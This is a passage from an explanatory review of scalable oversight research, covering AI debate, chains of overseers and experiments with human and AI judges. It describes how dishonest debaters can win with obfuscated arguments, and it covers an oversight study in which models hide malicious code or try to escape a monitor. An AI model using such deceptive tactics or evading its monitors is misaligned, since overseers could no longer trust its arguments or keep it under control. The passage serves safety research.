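The results so far are modest. Recchia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break questions and answers into facts that a web search could check, then combine the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking a model directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that evidence for evaluating a model's work step by step comes mainly from mathematics and coding. Individual steps in mathematics often have verifiable answers, but steps in open-ended work often do not. According to the review, it is too early to say whether step-by-step evaluation, recursive reward modelling or debate works best for AI agents.

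Debate can also be recursive, with the debaters choosing which disputed claim to examine next. But a dishonest debater may use an obfuscated argument, which is so long or complex that no participant can find its flaw.

### How mistakes add up

If a judgment requires 20 independent checks and each is right 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 100 checks, it is about 13%. For all 20 to be right 95% of the time, each check would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

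How a mistake affects the final verdict depends on how the checks are combined. In a calculation where every step uses the previous result, one mistake can make the final answer wrong. The judge of the drug report might instead reject it if any claim fails its check. With 20 claims, the judge would then wrongly reject a completely correct report 33% of the time. But if exactly one claim is false, the check on that claim catches it 98% of the time.

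The judge could reduce false alarms by allowing one failed check per report. This would lower the rate of wrongly rejected reports to 6%, but the judge would then approve 69% of reports that contain exactly one false claim. Rechecking any claim that fails is a better option, if the judge has the time and skill.

If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three judges on each claim would also raise the chance of getting all 20 right to about 98%. AI judges often share errors, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

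Splitting up a task also creates more work. A long report could contain hundreds of claims, and an AI research system could produce many such reports a day. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* states that its authors knew of no research on extending human oversight to that much AI output. If AI helpers do most of the checking, the final verdict depends on their accuracy as well as the judge's.

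### Chains of overseers

In another form of recursion, a trusted AI supervises a slightly more capable one, which then supervises a still more capable one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it, and used this to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

The study used four games. In the first, a group tries to identify a hidden saboteur through conversation. In the second, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In the third, a reviewer looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program. In the fourth, a role-play, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

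The researchers rated the models with Elo scores, which chess uses to compare players. Each model has one score as an overseer and another as the model being overseen, because it may be better at one role than the other. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is how many points the overseen model's score is above the overseer's. If the scores are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the overseen model is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about 9% of the time.

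Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a measure of general ability. They expected scores to stay flat until a model was able enough to understand the game, then rise steadily with ability, and level off once the model had mastered it. Scores in a simple counting game followed this pattern.

In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In the code game, extra ability helped the attackers more than the reviewers. The stronger attackers' programs more often worked as intended, though they did not hide malicious behaviour any better.

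For a target model 400 points above the initial overseer in general ability, and with the best number of links in the chain, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the saboteur, 10.0% for reviewing code and 9.4% for preventing the escape. The debate rate is much higher than the others but only 1.7 percentage points above what a judge would get by picking a side at random.

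Adding links can help because each overseer then faces a smaller gap, but every link has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability. The target is 800 points more capable, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's score in either role. The formula then gives these results:

| Links in the chain | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
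|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Four links are best in this example. With ten, each link is less likely to fail, but there are more links that could. If the overseer had no advantage over an equally capable model, one link would be best, with only about a 1% chance of success. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight so that the task favours the overseer and greater ability helps the overseer more than the model being overseen.

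These numbers are a poor guide to how often real oversight would fail. The researchers told models to play deceptive roles, and they calculated the results for chains of overseers instead of testing them. The calculation assumes that the links are independent and that each model becomes a trustworthy overseer once the previous one succeeds. In practice, a flaw that one overseer misses could carry over to the next.

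Recchia and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the apparent advantage of better judges in debate. The questions did not get harder as the judges became more capable, so the better judges may have worked out more of the answers themselves without being any better at evaluating the arguments.

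## How is debate supposed to help a judge who knows less than the debaters?

In a debate between two AIs, the judge may be unable to check either AI's whole argument. But each AI wins by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge may only have to settle one narrow point they disagree on.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. It has four steps:

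1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most useful true information.

One AI's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping the other hide a mistake. A model trains by debating a copy of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go, and is rewarded for winning. After training, the model can answer questions without debating. A reward model can judge most of the training debates to save human time.

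In debate, each AI chooses its own answer, although researchers often assign one debater the wrong answer in experiments. Researchers hope that both AIs learn to answer honestly, because a false answer gives the opponent something to attack. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They wrote that only experiments could show where this holds, and their first test used images of handwritten digits instead of language.

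In one example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each statement, so the debate should continue until one side has no good reply.

The exchange leaves out most of what someone could say about the two places, such as which has nicer beaches. It follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice answered Bob's first statement by switching to Hawaii, she would admit that Alaska was not the best choice. Changing one's mind is often sensible in an ordinary discussion, but here both debaters should have started with the best answer they could find.

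### Narrowing a claim to one step

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, gives a small example about prime numbers. One debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8, and supports this by claiming that 5 of them are no larger than 10. The opponent objects that there are only 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). The first debater now has to account for the 5, and claims that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". The opponent disputes the second claim. The judge checks 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and finds only one prime.

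The dishonest debater can exploit the ambiguity of the word "between". If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the debater has then counted 5 twice. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the opponent cross-examine by questioning a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't choose whichever meaning has since become convenient. It has to commit to one meaning, and either one exposes a mistake.

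A judge could count the primes up to 20 without help, but the method works for much larger numbers. Each round halves the range, so about 30 rounds narrow a dispute about the primes up to a billion to a single number. The judge adds two numbers in each round and checks whether one number is prime at the end.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate might narrow a dispute about a large change to a program. One AI writes the change, and a second AI reviews it and claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, claiming that the software library it relies on behaves differently. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different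 version. A human judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

A judge can sometimes settle a point without knowing what its terms mean. If both debaters agree that every wug has exactly one dax, the judge can reject a claim that some wug has two. Irving and colleagues give a similar example from advanced mathematics but expect it to leave readers uneasy. A debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, and much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to such simple rules.

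### Consultancy as a comparison

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to measure what the opposing debater contributes. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, and the judge may question the AI. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be correct only half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy to represent RLHF, where people also judge a model's answers without an opponent to point out flaws. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that consultancy has the same structure as an ordinary conversation in which someone questions a chatbot about its answer. In both cases the judge has to think of the right question, whereas in a debate an opponent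 who knows as much as the first AI can ask it.

### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A program whose steps quadruple when the question doubles in length meets this limit, but one whose steps double with every extra letter does not.

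Given a proof, such a judge can decide problems in a class called NP, in which every correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. One example is whether a van can visit 1,000 addresses in under 500 miles. Finding a route may be extremely hard, but to check a proposed route, the judge only has to add up the distances.

With two debaters, a judge can settle some questions without reading a full proof. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A proof would need a reply to everything the second player might do, which could be far too long to read, but the debaters can play the game instead. If the first player can force a win, a perfect debater on that side will win, and the judge only has to check that both followed the rules.

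This kind of problem belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it contains much more. Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if two optimal debaters argue for enough rounds. In symbols, a judge with a proof can decide whether

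∃x H(q, x)

while a judge with two debaters can decide whether

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, each x is a statement, and H is the judge's verdict. The first line means that some proof makes the judge say yes. The second means that the first debater can choose an opening statement, then a further statement for any reply, and so on, so that the judge says yes at the end.

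"Optimal" means that each debater always finds the best possible statement, no matter how much computing this takes. In the board game, a debater would have to foresee every possible continuation. The theorem also assumes that training has produced such debaters and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since they don't expect any practical AI to solve everything in PSPACE.

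### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes led experiments at OpenAI that showed how much depends on the debaters' unlimited computing power. People played both the debaters and the judges in debates about short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Only the debaters understood the physics. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

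At first, even smart judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of their arguments, so the team made each round focus on one disputed claim. The dishonest debaters then used vague terms in whichever sense suited them. For example, "the iceberg's displacement" might or might not include the air inside the iceberg. The team added cross-examination to prevent this, but then found another problem that they could not fix.

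In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that, without friction, both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

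In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. As far as the team could tell, for every physics question they had studied, a dishonest debater could construct a false argument whose flaw neither side could find.

Their simplest illustration uses a huge number. Both debaters know from a reliable test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that the huge number is prime because it has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that form, but they consider the physics arguments harder to recognise.

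A liar can build such arguments by picking a smaller claim that is about as likely to be true as false, then arguing that it is true and that it implies the wrong answer. One of these two statements is false, but nobody knows which. The liar then splits each statement the same way. In an idealised version, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. An honest debater who has to guess which half to challenge in each round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one.

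When a debater says a long argument must contain a mistake but can't find it, the judge can't tell whether the debater is right, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. If the judge trusts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, obfuscated arguments win, but if the judge distrusts them, honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish.

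The honest debater may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to explain why. An experienced physicist might sense that an approach to a problem will go badly, and an AI could learn similar instincts from data. Barnes and Christiano think that on many questions, experts are right to be 90% confident but could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

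The paper concludes that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust essentially only what those debaters can verify. In complexity terms, this reduces debate from PSPACE to MA, a class similar to NP except that the judge may check a proof at random points and accept a small chance of error.

Irving argues in his 80,000 Hours interview that any method of scalable oversight, including amplification and Constitutional AI, could have this problem, because each relies on a model to supply reasons for or against an answer. The model may be good at finding reasons to believe a false claim but unable to find the stronger reasons to reject it, so the claim is accepted. In amplification, this can happen when someone splits a question into parts that the model doesn't know how to answer. Irving considers this failure fairly likely, though not certain for every method, once AI systems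 are too capable for people to supervise reliably.

The experimental evidence is limited because it comes from a small group of people arguing about physics, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. AIs could be better than people at building arguments with hard-to-find flaws, or at finding those flaws.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the honest debater needs only a little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and can win even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

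One AI writes out its entire argument step by step. The other reads all of it and names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation doesn't work because an honest opponent can go through every step, and each is simple enough for a person to judge. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. For example, human raters training an AI to write contracts might read only a few sentences of each contract.

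The protocol also allows for disagreement among people. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If the other AI objects, human raters examine the study, and the first AI wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. The number of judgments needed grows with the square of how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's judgments, so a conclusion that is twice as sensitive needs about four times as many.

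The method assumes that the AI can write a complete argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible in practice. An AI may reason in a compact form of its own, and its reasoning could be vastly longer when written out for people. If the length of the human version grew as the cube of the AI's, 10,000 steps of AI reasoning would become a trillion. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, as in the original game, and obfuscated arguments could become a problem again.

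The method also assumes that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. During training, only the judge asks real people, while the debaters rely on what they have learned about how people would answer.

### Putting a probability on each claim

In prover-estimator debate, described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI (the prover) splits its claim into smaller ones, and another (the estimator) states how likely each of these is to be true. The prover then has to pick one of the smaller claims and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. This avoids writing everything out. It also doesn't require an honest debater to find the flaw in an argument, as the opponent had to in the original game, because the prover has to find a flaw in the estimator's probabilities instead.

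In the example of the huge number, the estimator could give a 50% chance to the claim that there is no factor below X and a 50% chance to the claim that there is none above it. The argument needs both claims to be true, so its chance of being right is at most 50%. To do better, the prover would have to show that one of the probabilities is wrong, but it doesn't know where the factors are either. If neither AI can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing.

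The new assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. An argument with 100 essential steps may fail this condition. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right falls to 37%. Evidence from many overlapping tests of a program is more stable, because it remains strong even if some of the tests are doubtful.

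The prover needs to find only one stable way to split up its claim. If it can't, it loses even when the claim is true. The protocol still rejects false claims in that case, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on very precise judgments about many vague claims.

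An earlier version's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The new protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning if its assumptions hold, but an honest AI cannot use it to establish a truth that only a delicate argument supports. Irving, a co-author, still said in his 2026 interview, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### How much a judge has to read

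*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) looks at how much of the judge's time a debate takes. It introduces debate query complexity, the minimum number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read from a debate's transcript to reach the correct verdict. It finds that the judge needs to read very few bits, even for complex problems. The debate about primes gives an idea of why, since the objections lead the judge to the disputed step and nobody needs to check the claims that both sides accept.

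In this work, the judge no longer has to read the whole debate but must still read the selected parts correctly. When a verdict depends on only a few bits, a mistake about one of them can reverse it. The measure also doesn't account for how hard each part is to judge, though one point might take a second to settle and another an afternoon.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts the questions in a debate that require human judgment. Its protocol aims to adapt to each problem, so that people answer only as many questions as that problem requires.

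### When the judge is wrong

Most of these theorems don't account for a judge who is mistaken. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate treats human judgments as correct by definition. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, the theorems guarantee only that debate will reach the answer that follows from their misjudgments.

A judge who is right about 99% of narrow questions can still be fooled, because a dishonest debater can influence which question the judge has to answer. Suppose the debater can build its argument in 200 ways, each with one false step, and the judge has an independent 1% chance of accepting each false step. The chance that at least one argument would succeed is then 87%. An honest opponent might find the false step and explain it clearly, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that this helps only if the judge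 recognises the flaw.

Irving and colleagues already worried about this in 2018, because people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. They suggested using a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argued that diverse juries could reduce the risk. A judge makes a systematic error every time a certain kind of question comes up, so repeating the debate before the same judge would not correct it.

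A larger jury helps only if most potential jurors would judge the step in question correctly. If 40% of them would misjudge it, the majority of a random jury of 11 would be wrong about 25% of the time. If 60% would misjudge it, the majority would be wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single juror's 60%.

A diverse jury can help when different groups make different mistakes. On a jury of three physicists, three lawyers and three programmers, an argument that fools only the physicists loses by six votes to three. An argument that exploits a mistake nearly everyone makes would still win.

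In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tried to design a debate that tolerates the judge's mistakes. He assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In his sketch, the debater attacking a claim may change some of the judgments, and the defender must still win. A claim that passes this test can't depend on just a few judgments that might be mistaken.

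The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would know what fraction to assume, since many important questions have no known answers to check the judgments against. Researchers could measure the error rate on questions with known answers, but people might make more mistakes on the others.

### Questioning a single AI

The guarantees for debate also require one of the two AIs to argue honestly, so some researchers have looked for ways to use a single untrusted AI instead. A theorem from 1992 shows that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful and possibly dishonest prover. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explains that this result doesn't extend to problems that depend on a "black box" such as human judgment, whose inner workings the judge can't see. The result for debate does, which is a reason to have a second AI.

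According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), earlier work avoided this problem by considering only problems whose answer stays the same if a small fraction of the judgments change. The paper proposes also letting the judge rewind the AI to an earlier point in the conversation and ask it something else.

Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a single AI and may make mistakes while checking its claims. The person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it as soon as one fails. Extra checks catch more false claims but also make mistaken rejections more likely. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule by testing requirements at random. If the schedule has 1,000 requirements and breaks one of them, each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. In a debate, an opponent who knew which requirement was broken could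 point straight to it.

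## Does debate make judges more accurate in experiments?

Debate has made judges more accurate in several experiments, most clearly when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not read. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, results were mixed, and some AI judges became less accurate after reading a debate. None of the debaters in these experiments were trained on the judge's verdicts, so the results don't show how debaters would behave after training that rewards winning.

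### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In early experiments with the QuALITY short stories, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for opposing answers in debates of one or two turns. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debates that short give the two sides little or no chance to respond to each other.

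In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. When the debaters were people, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer. Debate did not have this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later found that debate between AI models made both human and AI judges more accurate. The judges' accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

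The hidden text helps explain these gains. The judge sees short quotations, and a program checks that each one appears in the story. A dishonest debater can quote selectively but cannot invent a passage, and the opponent can quote the lines the first debater omitted. A judge who knows nothing about the story may need only one telling quotation. But future AI systems will probably differ from people in more than what they have read. Kenton and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether debate also helps a judge who has all the evidence but reasons less well.

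### When the judge has the same information

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, science, logic and questions about images, the debaters and the judge had the same information, and the judge was usually a weaker model. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges ranged from the small model Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

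When the judges couldn't see the article, debate made all of them except Gemma 7B more accurate than they were unaided. But all the judges, even weak ones, were more accurate when they read the article than when they relied on a debate about it.

On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained a little accuracy from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's change could be due to chance. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate with debate than without it. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to use the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, which were no more capable than it was. They also suspect that training teaches models to answer questions directly and gives them little practice at weighing opposing arguments. If so, training them to judge debates might improve the results.

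Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge could score 84% by always agreeing, without catching any mistakes.

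The AI judges came close to doing this, and the consultant convinced them about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made them much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher than with the consultant alone, and often lower. The opponent could still be useful if the verdicts serve as rewards, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

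People can also find a single AI equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models arguing for true and false claims were equally persuasive when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were less persuasive when people were already confident of the truth. But 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

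### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues had no strong opinions about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people do have strong opinions. The judges were 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The 121 factual claims included, for example, whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Participants judged a claim, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and judged it again. They could ask questions, and the models had reference sources to cite.

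Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points in the mainstream group but only 4.7 among the sceptics, which could be chance. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so the difference came from consultancy, which lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

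A single consultant was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, but still often talked human judges out of a correct one. Judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from switching from a right answer to a wrong one. In the mainstream group, judges did this in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who were confidently wrong. Of the judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33% changed to the right one after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

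Carro and colleagues tested beliefs on less familiar subjects. About half the participants started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, for example, will probably wrongly answer a question about 1970s policy on supersonic flight. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question about that topic in three turns of up to 100 words each.

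The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five versions of the experiment. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The size of the debate gain is hard to interpret because that group started below the 50% that guessing would give. If reading a debate had only made everyone choose again at random, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. With roughly 100 people in each version, a final score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. Adding the people who read a debate and then discussed it in groups gives better evidence. In this combined sample, 61.3% of judgments were right after the debate, before any discussion. Among judgments with confidence of 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% were right, so confidence was some guide to who had understood the debate.

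### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues also tested juries by combining individual verdicts into group votes. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. When confident jurors' votes were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This weighted vote was the most accurate method the study tried with people. However, both kinds of vote reuse people's judgments from the other versions of the experiment, so they are not a separate test.

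Discussing the debate did not clearly make people more accurate. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes, 63.0% of people were right after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. In another version, each person discussed the debate with two AI models told to defend opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Human juries therefore did best with the simplest method, in which everyone read the debate and voted alone.

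### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, which could already answer most of the questions correctly. The table shows how six of them did.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
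| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma, a small open model, fell from well above chance to no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% after it heard a single consultant.

To make the AI judges more like the human ones, the researchers instructed them to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Accuracy before the debate then dropped to around 50%, leaving much more room for improvement. Debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference to the other three large models. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate.

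These planted beliefs are an imperfect stand-in for real ones. The model was told to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments. Rahman and colleagues used a similar method and got a better result. Their AI judges with human-like personas were 78.5% accurate after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' existing knowledge.

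Juries of AI judges gave little benefit. Votes among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not become significantly more accurate after a debate, and panels of seven did no better. Making three copies discuss the case until they agreed lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. During these discussions, judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority.

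Discussion helped when the panel was varied. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while in panels of seven identical judges it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The varied judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of mixing models and mixing personas.

### A critic that is free to agree

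In most of these experiments, one debater has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops that rule. One copy of a model proposes an answer, and a second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model from the same developer then judges whether the answer is correct. Nothing is hidden from the judge. In the baseline, the proposer explains its own answer without a critic.

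The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that transforms one grid into another. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a forum post by the same researchers, covers the same experiments and adds mathematics problems. The table combines both accounts to show how much the critic changed the judge's accuracy.

| Judge (and the model it judged) | Task | Change in accuracy |
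|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Opus 4.6) | Puzzles | +10.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Puzzles | +10.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B (Qwen3.5-122B) | Code | +7.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B (Qwen3.5-122B) | Mathematics | +2.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20B (gpt-oss-120B) | Mathematics | +5.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20B (gpt-oss-120B) | Code | +1.3 points, not significant |
| Qwen3-4B (Qwen3.5-35B) | Mathematics | +1.5 points, not significant |
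| Qwen3-4B (Qwen3.5-35B) | Code | +0.6 points, not significant |

On puzzles and code, the improvement came mostly from judges rejecting more wrong answers, for example because the critic had found an input that made a program fail. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. The judges that gained nothing on code met neither condition. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer 67–82% of the time when there was no critic, but only 16–31% of the time when there was one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the arguments.

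The forum post describes this as a capability threshold that the judge must pass, but general ability does not seem to determine where the threshold lies. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself and still gained, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and did not. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty, but it suggests that a judge needs to be good at checking more than at solving. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on a few model pairs.

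Even the judges that became more accurate were not checking the critic very well. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 88% when the critic was right about a programming problem and 47% when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge was largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, though the critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which may explain some of the gap.

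The result for gpt-oss-20B in mathematics also looks weaker when the baseline is a judge that sees only the answer. On the study's main measure, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, the judge scored 0.750 with the answer alone. Adding the proposer's defence of the answer lowered the score to 0.682, and adding the critic for a full debate raised it only to 0.746.

Julian Michael objected in the comments that this measure could favour debate, because it penalises a judge who approves almost everything, as judges tend to do in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues replied with the plain accuracies in the table, which still show gains. Michael also argued that a critic who may agree is closer to a grading aid than to adversarial debate, and that scalable oversight needs adversarial tests. The researchers accepted that their debate was not adversarial. Their results are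 therefore better evidence about the value of a second opinion than about what happens when a capable model tries to deceive the judge.

Removing every rebuttal after the critic's first statement made almost no difference on puzzles and code. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. These results fit poorly with the theory, in which later rounds narrow a dispute to a step the judge can check. But the debaters in these studies argued freely and were not required to narrow the dispute. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this style of debate. Training might also teach debaters to use the later rounds better.

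### Asking the debaters to settle it themselves

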